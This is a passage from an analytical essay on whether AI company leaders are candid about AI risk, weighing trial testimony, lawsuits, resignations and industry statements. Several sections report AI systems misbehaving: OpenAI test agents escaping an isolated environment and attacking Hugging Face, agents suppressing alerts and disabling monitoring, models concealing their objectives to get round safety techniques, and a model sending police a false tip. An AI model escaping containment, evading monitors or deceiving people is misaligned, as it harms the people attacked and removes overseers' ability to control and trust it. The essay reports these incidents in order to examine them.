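Much of the evidence was about money and control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his children to inherit control. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. That gives him a strong motive to play down the dangers of AI, but it is not evidence that he did.

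The early emails are more informative about danger. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He had already called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post that February, which the Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes in its own lawsuit. The email added a competitive motive but revealed no fear that he hadn't already made public.

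Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and Musk's companion, testified that there had been many early discussions about how to avoid setting off an arms race, California Insider reports. OpenAI published a similar worry in its 2018 charter, so it was not hiding it. It is doubtful whether the company acted on that worry, since its release of ChatGPT in 2022 did a great deal to start the race. Zilis complained that the company had not told the board about the release beforehand.

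In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, wrote an email that conflicts with what the company had told the public. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Sutskever told Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, partly because an unscrupulous person could use shared research to build something unsafe. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, for "recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." The announcement was not a lie, because it had not promised permanent openness. But a researcher who joined OpenAI for its openness would have wanted to know that its founders expected it to become less open.

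### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal journal through discovery. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, he described his public commitment to the non-profit mission as "a lie". When Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case in January 2026, she wrote that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", but she was deciding only whether a jury should hear the case.

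OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had picked a few lines from hundreds of pages of private reflection, "staged for maximum misrepresentation". They have a point about the most damaging phrase. In the longer passage, from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he did not want to tell Musk the founders were committed to the non-profit, because that would have been a lie if they set up a company three months later. He seems more to be trying to avoid a lie than admitting to one. He also wrote that starting a for-profit company and cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left.

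Brockman's journal is good evidence that he understood how Musk might feel misled. It is also unusually good evidence of his private beliefs in general, because he wrote it for himself. But in the published extracts he was worrying about money and his co-founder, not about whether AI would hurt anyone.

### Testimony about safety reviews

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to safety. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the deployment safety board before release. She said this was false. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, calls it a lie, while Futurism's *Under Oath* says he told her this "incorrectly". Futurism's word is safer because Murati could know that the lawyers had said no such thing, but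 Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered what they told him.

Murati was also concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. If she is right, Altman told at least one of those people something he did not believe. Murati now runs a rival company, so she has a stake of her own. Sutskever's testimony gives her some support. He said he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board fired Altman, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

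Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, also testified about that decision. Toner had said on a 2024 podcast that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was one incident that worried the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

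Altman denied misleading anyone in the company. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said under cross-examination (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the firing for OpenAI, which announced in March 2024 that the firm had concluded the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. That conclusion and Toner's complaint can both be true, because directors who cannot rely on what they are told about safety have lost trust in the chief executive, even if they don't think any product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed Toner's complaint.

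If all of Murati's and Toner's testimony is accurate, it shows that Altman misinformed colleagues and directors, but not what he thought about the danger of the models. A chief executive might skip a safety review because he knows the model would fail it, or because he is so sure it would pass that he considers the review a waste of time.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's complaint

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its tests.

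California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests of AI agents "under strict control and with constant oversight" but failed to follow its own policies, including a promise of continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. The state makes all these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things it thinks are true but has not yet proved.

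Like the dispute over whether Theranos used its own machines, this one is about present facts, but the complaint leaves open whether OpenAI lied. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. If staff ignored the signs, somebody knew that the promised oversight was failing, but if they missed them, the company may have sincerely believed in a monitoring system that did not work. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own attack, which fits the second explanation better, though someone there must have known how much of the testing anybody was watching.

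In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments. Testers often have to remove some protections, because a company can't find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. Removing them makes it more important to isolate and monitor the tests, and the state's case is stronger on that point.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number as 28. Either way, OpenAI seems to have told a regulator about at least 50 incidents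 that it had not made public.

This mismatch suggests deception only if both figures count the same kind of incident. OpenAI may have answered a broad request from the state but published only the incidents that affected outsiders. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden web page and one that broke into a company could each count as a loss of control. The admission is also in the state's words, and OpenAI's own answer may be more guarded. If the company presented its public list as complete, the difference would be hard to explain innocently.

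Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. So the state has apparently sued without seeing the internal messages that would show what staff believed.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had released a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

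Some of Bonta's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, which is a fair reply to the charge of secrecy. The tobacco companies did not publish their most damaging results. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

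These disclosures are a weaker reply to the charge of deception, because most of them came after the attack, and Hugging Face had found the intrusion first. A promise of constant oversight that was false in June is still false, even though the company was candid about its failure in August. Similar trouble at rival companies also doesn't justify what OpenAI said about its own controls.

### Florida's allegation of suppressed warnings

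At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT has allegedly done to children and other users. Florida sued first, and its suit comes closest to the tobacco pattern. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fortune, 2026).

The complaint itself is more cautious. In it, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief. The state can therefore prove what the company told its customers, but it still needs evidence of what the company knew, which discovery could provide. Until then, Uthmeier's accusation is weaker evidence than Murati's deposition, which is at least a firsthand account.

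Press releases are even weaker evidence. Pennsylvania is one of 15 states seeking answers about the July attack, and its Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. But California's complaint describes models that OpenAI was still testing.

### What employees could say before and after 2024

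Employees are the most likely source of a company's private views, and OpenAI used to make it expensive for them to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, refused to sign, even though he thought he would lose most of his family's wealth.

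Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to former employees' shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company similar powers. He may have signed them without reading them. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements within days. While the agreements were in force, though, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had nothing worrying to report.

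The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that the companies had substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. They asked for an end to non-disparagement agreements, an anonymous way to raise concerns, and protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

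The letter alleged that hidden information existed but did not disclose any. Kokotajlo, who signed it, gave the *New York Times* one example, saying that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied it, but the company later investigated and confirmed that Kokotajlo was right. The false denial could easily have been sincere, since a spokesman knows only what other departments tell him, which is also a reason to let employees talk.

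### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

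Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. If so, the company has given different reasons in private and in public. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes. They deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to *The Information*, a technology news site, and say the story undermined their own work.

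Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three researchers broke or the messages it says broke them. The researchers have an interest in clearing their names, and OpenAI in not appearing to punish the people who helped investigate it.

The letter reveals no secret about the danger itself. Its main technical concern is that researchers are losing the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had already said publicly that this ability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The dismissed employees who wrote it also say that they could disagree openly and raise safety concerns until they were dismissed. This is useful evidence in OpenAI's favour because they have reason to resent the company. However, they fear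 that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut back outside evaluators' work. In November, on the day California sued, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Altman had promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's in September, which sounds broader.

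### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Far less private material has surfaced about how executives at the other leading companies rate the danger. That is weak evidence that they have been candid, because a company's internal documents usually stay private until someone sues, and Elon Musk, a wealthy co-founder, sued OpenAI.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups suing all five companies relied heavily on what executives had already said in public. In their complaint, they describe the companies as "frank" and quote the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Musk's comparison of developing AI to "summoning the demon". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was milder, acknowledging safety concerns and the need to keep control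 of superintelligence.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its share registration statement, where it said that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies have legal reasons to list every imaginable risk in such a document, so the warning doesn't prove what Amodei believes. But it does show that Anthropic told both the public and investors that the danger was severe. In the company's best-known leaked memo, which *Wired* published in July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this might enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from its success was a difficult principle "to run a business on".

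Leaks from Google and Meta have concerned particular products. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees had internally called its chatbot Bard "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled her team's finding that it was not ready. Google launched it anyway, publicly describing it as an experiment that could make mistakes. This was gentler than the employees' descriptions, but it did admit the fault. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called those passages mistakes and removed them. Parents could not have guessed from Meta's public statements that such rules existed. Of all these leaks, this is probably the closest to a tobacco memo, though it concerned harm to children from existing chatbots, not the loss of control over more powerful systems.

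Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, after leaving OpenAI. His suit against OpenAI produced a little testimony about his own attitude to risk. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), an OpenAI employee said Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety. A former OpenAI safety employee conceded, as a "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Neither remark shows what Musk thinks the danger is. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the company apologised publicly and blamed a faulty update to Grok's instructions.

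The companies' own incident reports support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common. Anthropic has disclosed that its models entered real outside systems during tests, and CNN and *The Indian Express* have reported that Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about unsolved murders. The police called the delay in reporting it unacceptable. These reports are fairly trustworthy about the incidents they describe because they are admissions against the companies' interests, but they don't show how many incidents the companies have left out.

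### How far this resembles the tobacco papers

The cigarette companies publicly called the danger of smoking unproven while privately treating it as real. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, have publicly described the danger of AI catastrophe in stronger terms than any in the published emails. An executive can still mislead people by speaking frankly about a distant catastrophe and then reassuring them about a nearby laboratory.

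California alleges that OpenAI told the public it had effective controls on its experiments. The alleged conduct looks more like what Purdue did after its first guilty plea, when it assured the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had controls, though its own records contradicted this. But nobody has yet produced an OpenAI document showing that its executives knew the controls were failing when they praised them.

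Such a document may exist. Musk's lawyers could search OpenAI's files, but they were trying to prove that its founders had betrayed a charity, so they had more reason to look for evidence of financial motives than for the results of safety tests. The states have a reason to look for those results, but getting them could take years. Tobacco litigation took decades to produce its archive, and Massachusetts is still arguing with ExxonMobil over witnesses seven years after suing. The most useful record California could obtain is the full list of the 80 or more incidents, with the date a senior executive learned of each one, to compare with what OpenAI was telling the public on that date.

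## Whether AI researchers' warnings and reassurances are sincere

Tobacco and oil executives told the public that the dangers of their products were unproven, whereas the heads of several AI companies say that their technology might kill everyone and continue to build it. Most researchers who give such warnings seem to mean them. The AI executives probably do too, but they have a strong motive to think that their own company should be the one to build the technology, and they tend to speak more mildly when they have a product or shares to sell. A sincere warning can still be wrong about the size of the danger.

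### Four explanations for what insiders say

Suppose a researcher at an AI company says in public that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. She might privately think the chance is 30% and be understating it, or think it is 1% and be exaggerating it. She might sincerely believe 10%, and also hold the convenient belief that the world will be safer if her employer builds the technology first. Or she might believe 10% and be about right.

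| Hypothesis | What insiders privately believe | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The danger is greater than they say | Stronger words in private, and the mildest words where candour would cost money |
| Marketing | The danger is smaller than they say | Warnings that peak when a company is selling or lobbying, and fade among people with nothing to sell |
| Self-serving sincerity | The danger is as great as they say, but less if their own lab leads | Frank warnings, continued building, and each lab trusting itself most |
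| Accurate sincerity | The danger is as great as they say | Similar estimates from informed outsiders, and early predictions that come true |

The same person can sincerely hold both accurate and self-serving beliefs, and may be right about the danger but biased about who should handle it. A company can also exaggerate to one audience and conceal information from another.

### The case that alarm sells AI

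*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the European research group AlgorithmWatch, supports the marketing argument with a good historical contrast. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them, whereas AI executives talk about enormous future harms. In March 2023 some of these executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law prompted by existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed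 that the story worked, rather than planning it in a secret meeting.

The strongest form of the argument doesn't depend on anyone stating a false fact. Nobody can disprove a prediction about a machine that does not exist yet. The prediction makes the current product sound powerful and its faults sound minor, and it suggests that only the makers understand the technology well enough to control it. It may also bring in customers. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) explains that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said of the attention Anthropic's warnings were getting, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

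Some of the companies' alarming stories have also left out reassuring details. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes one that OpenAI told in the report it published with GPT-4, without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. OpenAI published the report voluntarily, and the magazine suggests that a frightening story is the best advertising a company could get. OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused a competitor of marketing through fear. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports his response to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release.

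### Replies to the marketing argument

The fear of advanced AI is much older than the companies building it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who worked in the field before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that such warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence months before he co-founded OpenAI, so the company's profits can't have created that belief. But a sincere, long-held belief can still help sell a product, and its age doesn't show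 why an executive repeats it in a particular week.

The timing of the warnings is mixed evidence on whether fear attracts investors. If it did, the companies should have sounded most frightened while raising money. In the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI was completing a $6.6 billion funding round, Altman published an essay predicting an age of prosperity, and the main drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI a few weeks later. But the loudest warnings came from Anthropic's staff in September 2026, just before its share offering. Those warnings do not look planned, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the AI companies that week as "in full panic" about public opinion.

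Fear also seems to be bad for business in some ways. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, and should profit from anything that makes AI sound powerful. Yet he complained that sceptics were "scaring people from making the investments in AI" (Fortune, 2026). The September warnings led politicians of both American parties to call for regulation. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's offering must be paused until someone had investigated the claims. This does not prove that the warnings weren't meant to help business, since a strategy can backfire. But a company trying to keep regulators away would have been foolish to keep issuing them.

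The argument that AI warnings are marketing is more convincing about how companies use the warnings than about whether the people who give them are lying. The tobacco industry publicised Ronald Fisher's doubts that smoking caused lung cancer, though he probably held them sincerely. An AI company could likewise make use of its researchers' sincere fears by giving more publicity to those who worry about future superintelligence than to those who worry about present-day fraud.

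### People who resigned or gave up shares

Someone who gives up money to warn people is unlikely to be trying to raise their employer's share price. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose his OpenAI shares when he refused the company's exit agreement in 2024. OpenAI later dropped its threat to the shares.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 100 million times. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, so he stood to gain from the success of a company he was criticising. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence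 about Anthropic's conduct, because he had been there only briefly and said he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He worried about what competition would make it do later.

Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, an article in the Greek edition of HuffPost, counts nine researchers besides Coxon who had resigned and given warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists some of the best known: Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely; Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024; and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma's warning got about a million views. Lichtenberg rightly says that Coxon's far larger audience does not make his claim more credible, since a claim can spread because people keep hearing it.

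Some of the employees who left kept building AI. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence. They may well have been sincere about the danger, but their next jobs fit the view that the technology is safe enough if they are the ones building it. Resignations are also a biased sample of employees' views, because employees who think the danger is overblown have no reason to leave and say so.

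Several of Coxon's colleagues supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader there, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by posting than Coxon did. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for its central problem seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

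Coxon also gave the best evidence so far for concealment. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*. This is one man's account, and he named nobody. The emails and journals disclosed in court do not show executives rating the danger much higher in private. If he is right, the executives' public statements understate their fear, whereas the marketing argument implies that they exaggerate it.

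### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet.

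*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

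So many senior people signed the statement that the fear is hard to dismiss as the view of a few eccentrics. But a signature is weak evidence of any one person's sincerity, because signing required little sacrifice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee risks little by signing something her chief executive supports, although nearly a quarter of the first signatories still hid their names.

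A company might ask the government to restrain everybody at once because it wants to protect its lead, or because it is frightened and thinks slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone worse. Its willingness to act against its own commercial interest is more informative. OpenAI paused some training after the attack, but on 28 August it began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has indicated that it will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless its competitors do.

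The statement's wording was milder than many signatories' own views. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, complained about the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of recent hacking incidents while signatories meant the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the statement but agrees that this phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because plainer words would have lost signatures. If so, the drafters let some readers think the risks were milder than the signatories believed, which comes close to paltering. But the signatories' stronger views were hardly secret, since many published their own comments, and the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

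### Why keeping shares shows faith in profits

In early 2026 Anthropic let employees sell shares at a $350 billion valuation. SightsIn Plus reports that investors had lined up as much as $6 billion to buy them, but many employees preferred to keep theirs. Employees who expected a catastrophe might still have kept their shares.

They would not have had much reason to. Suppose an employee has shares worth $1 million today, which she expects to be worth $2 million in five years if humanity survives. Let p be the chance that it does not. If everyone is dead, cash and shares are equally useless, so:

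expected value of selling = (1 − p) × $1 million

expected value of keeping = (1 − p) × $2 million

Keeping the shares is twice as good as selling them whether p, the chance of extinction, is 1% or 50%, because it reduces the value of both choices by the same proportion. Only a very high estimate would persuade her to sell and spend the money while she could. Investors think much the same way. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P told Axios "No" when asked whether they cared about an AI apocalypse.

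Whether employees keep their shares is better evidence of what they believe about smaller dangers. An employee who expected a product failure that customers would survive but that would ruin the company, for example through lawsuits, would want to sell. So if most staff keep their shares, they probably don't expect such a failure, or they expect the company to survive it.

The test that worked for Canadian financial advisers also fails here for another reason, which is that the advisers could have avoided the funds they sold, but nobody who works on AI can opt out of an extinction. Sharing the danger gives AI researchers little reason to be honest with themselves. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people deceive themselves less when their mistakes hurt them, but a comforting belief does an individual engineer almost no harm, because her opinion hardly changes the odds of a catastrophe, and it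 makes a great difference to whether she can enjoy her job.

### What the companies tell different audiences

An insider can warn about AI in general and reassure people about one model without contradiction, because the two statements address different questions. Hubinger did both in September, when he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

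Companies also have different incentives when they warn about AI in general than when they describe their own models. A general warning drives away few customers, because it applies equally to competitors and concerns the future. Admitting that a new model is unsafe could stop its release. An executive's frankness about extinction is therefore poor evidence that his company is honest about a particular product or test. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns this more specific kind of honesty.

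Anthropic's warning to investors allows a closer comparison with what Amodei says in public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. But the document was written partly to ward off lawsuits, so its wording matters more than its length.

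The filing's sentence about extinction, quoted in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". It goes on to say that advanced AI "could" pose existential risks if developers do not take appropriate precautions, but does not specify who raised the concerns or how likely they thought the danger was. A reader of that sentence alone would not guess that Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot".

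That seems fair about the sentence on extinction, but other parts of the filing are blunter. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are might decline as a result. It also said that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. These are awkward admissions for a company that markets itself on safety, and they are specific enough to check later. The filing as a whole looks more like sincere belief toned down by lawyers than the work of a company that privately thinks the danger is imaginary.

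A company's spending on safety is also evidence of whether its warnings are sincere. Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research in a draft of its IPO filing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), it had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for research in a sample week in July went to safety. Safety research may need less computing power than training larger models does, and one week may not be typical. Still, 6% is a surprisingly small share for a company whose leaders think there is a serious chance that the technology will kill everyone.

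AI companies' warnings and interests often conflict when they lobby. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reported by TIME). A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, while Anthropic cautiously supported a revised version. Someone who fears extinction can honestly think a particular bill is badly written, and OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead. But a company's support for regulation in principle is worth little if it opposes every bill that would bind it.

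Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raises the suspicion that its warnings are self-serving. Amodei has warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and has called for a crackdown on companies that train their models by copying the outputs of others. Free models also compete with Anthropic's on price. The company says it has never advocated banning open-weight models. Its warnings about them could be both correct and good for its business, so they deserve more checking than its warnings about its own models, which serve its interests less.

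### Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger

The same clues should apply to people who play down the risk. When Huang says that fear is driving away investment, he says what you would expect given Nvidia's interests, and he gives up nothing by saying it. He may be completely sincere, but critics who discount Amodei's warnings because Anthropic might profit from them should discount Huang's reassurances at least as heavily.

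The table applies the same questions to five frontier developers. The shares of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" come from a count by Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, and rely on LinkedIn's headcounts for each company.

| Company | What its leader has said | Staff who signed | What fits badly with those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe | 9.8% | It released a new model ten days after Amodei published an essay on pacing AI |
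| OpenAI | Altman: extinction is a global priority | 3.3% | It opposed SB 1047 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: extinction is a global priority | 1.9%, including other Google staff | Google opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, in 2016: fear of an AI takeover is more hysterical than valid | Not counted | Its chief scientist signed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk: up to a 20% chance of extinction | Not counted | Musk founded xAI in the year he called for a moratorium |

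The percentages do not measure how many employees share the fear, because many work in sales or administration, some may not have seen the statement, and others may share the fear but dislike the proposed policy. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so its higher figure may reflect whom it hires more than what they learn there.

The leaders of the five companies differ a great deal in how much alarm they express, roughly in line with what each man was saying before he had a frontier model to sell. If alarm were mainly a sales technique, all five companies should use it about equally, since they sell similar products. The differences fit sincere disagreement better than a shared strategy.

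### Lab staff and outside experts

The public knows what AI company staff believe mostly from those who chose to speak. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a wider group, researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, about the long-term effects of AI. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about such an outcome from losing control of advanced AI. Hinton has said 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

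Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Amodei's range are therefore higher than the typical outside estimate, but not vastly higher. If insiders were inventing the danger, so many researchers elsewhere would be unlikely to reach similar figures. But the survey has selection problems, because only about one in six of the invited researchers took part, and those who found the subject important may have been more likely to reply. Some respondents also worked for AI companies.

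Self-selection pushes the average estimate of the danger among the companies' staff in both directions. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy have less reason to join a company that is trying to build it, which raises the average. People who think the danger is intolerable stay away or quit, which lowers it. An outsider cannot tell which effect is larger.

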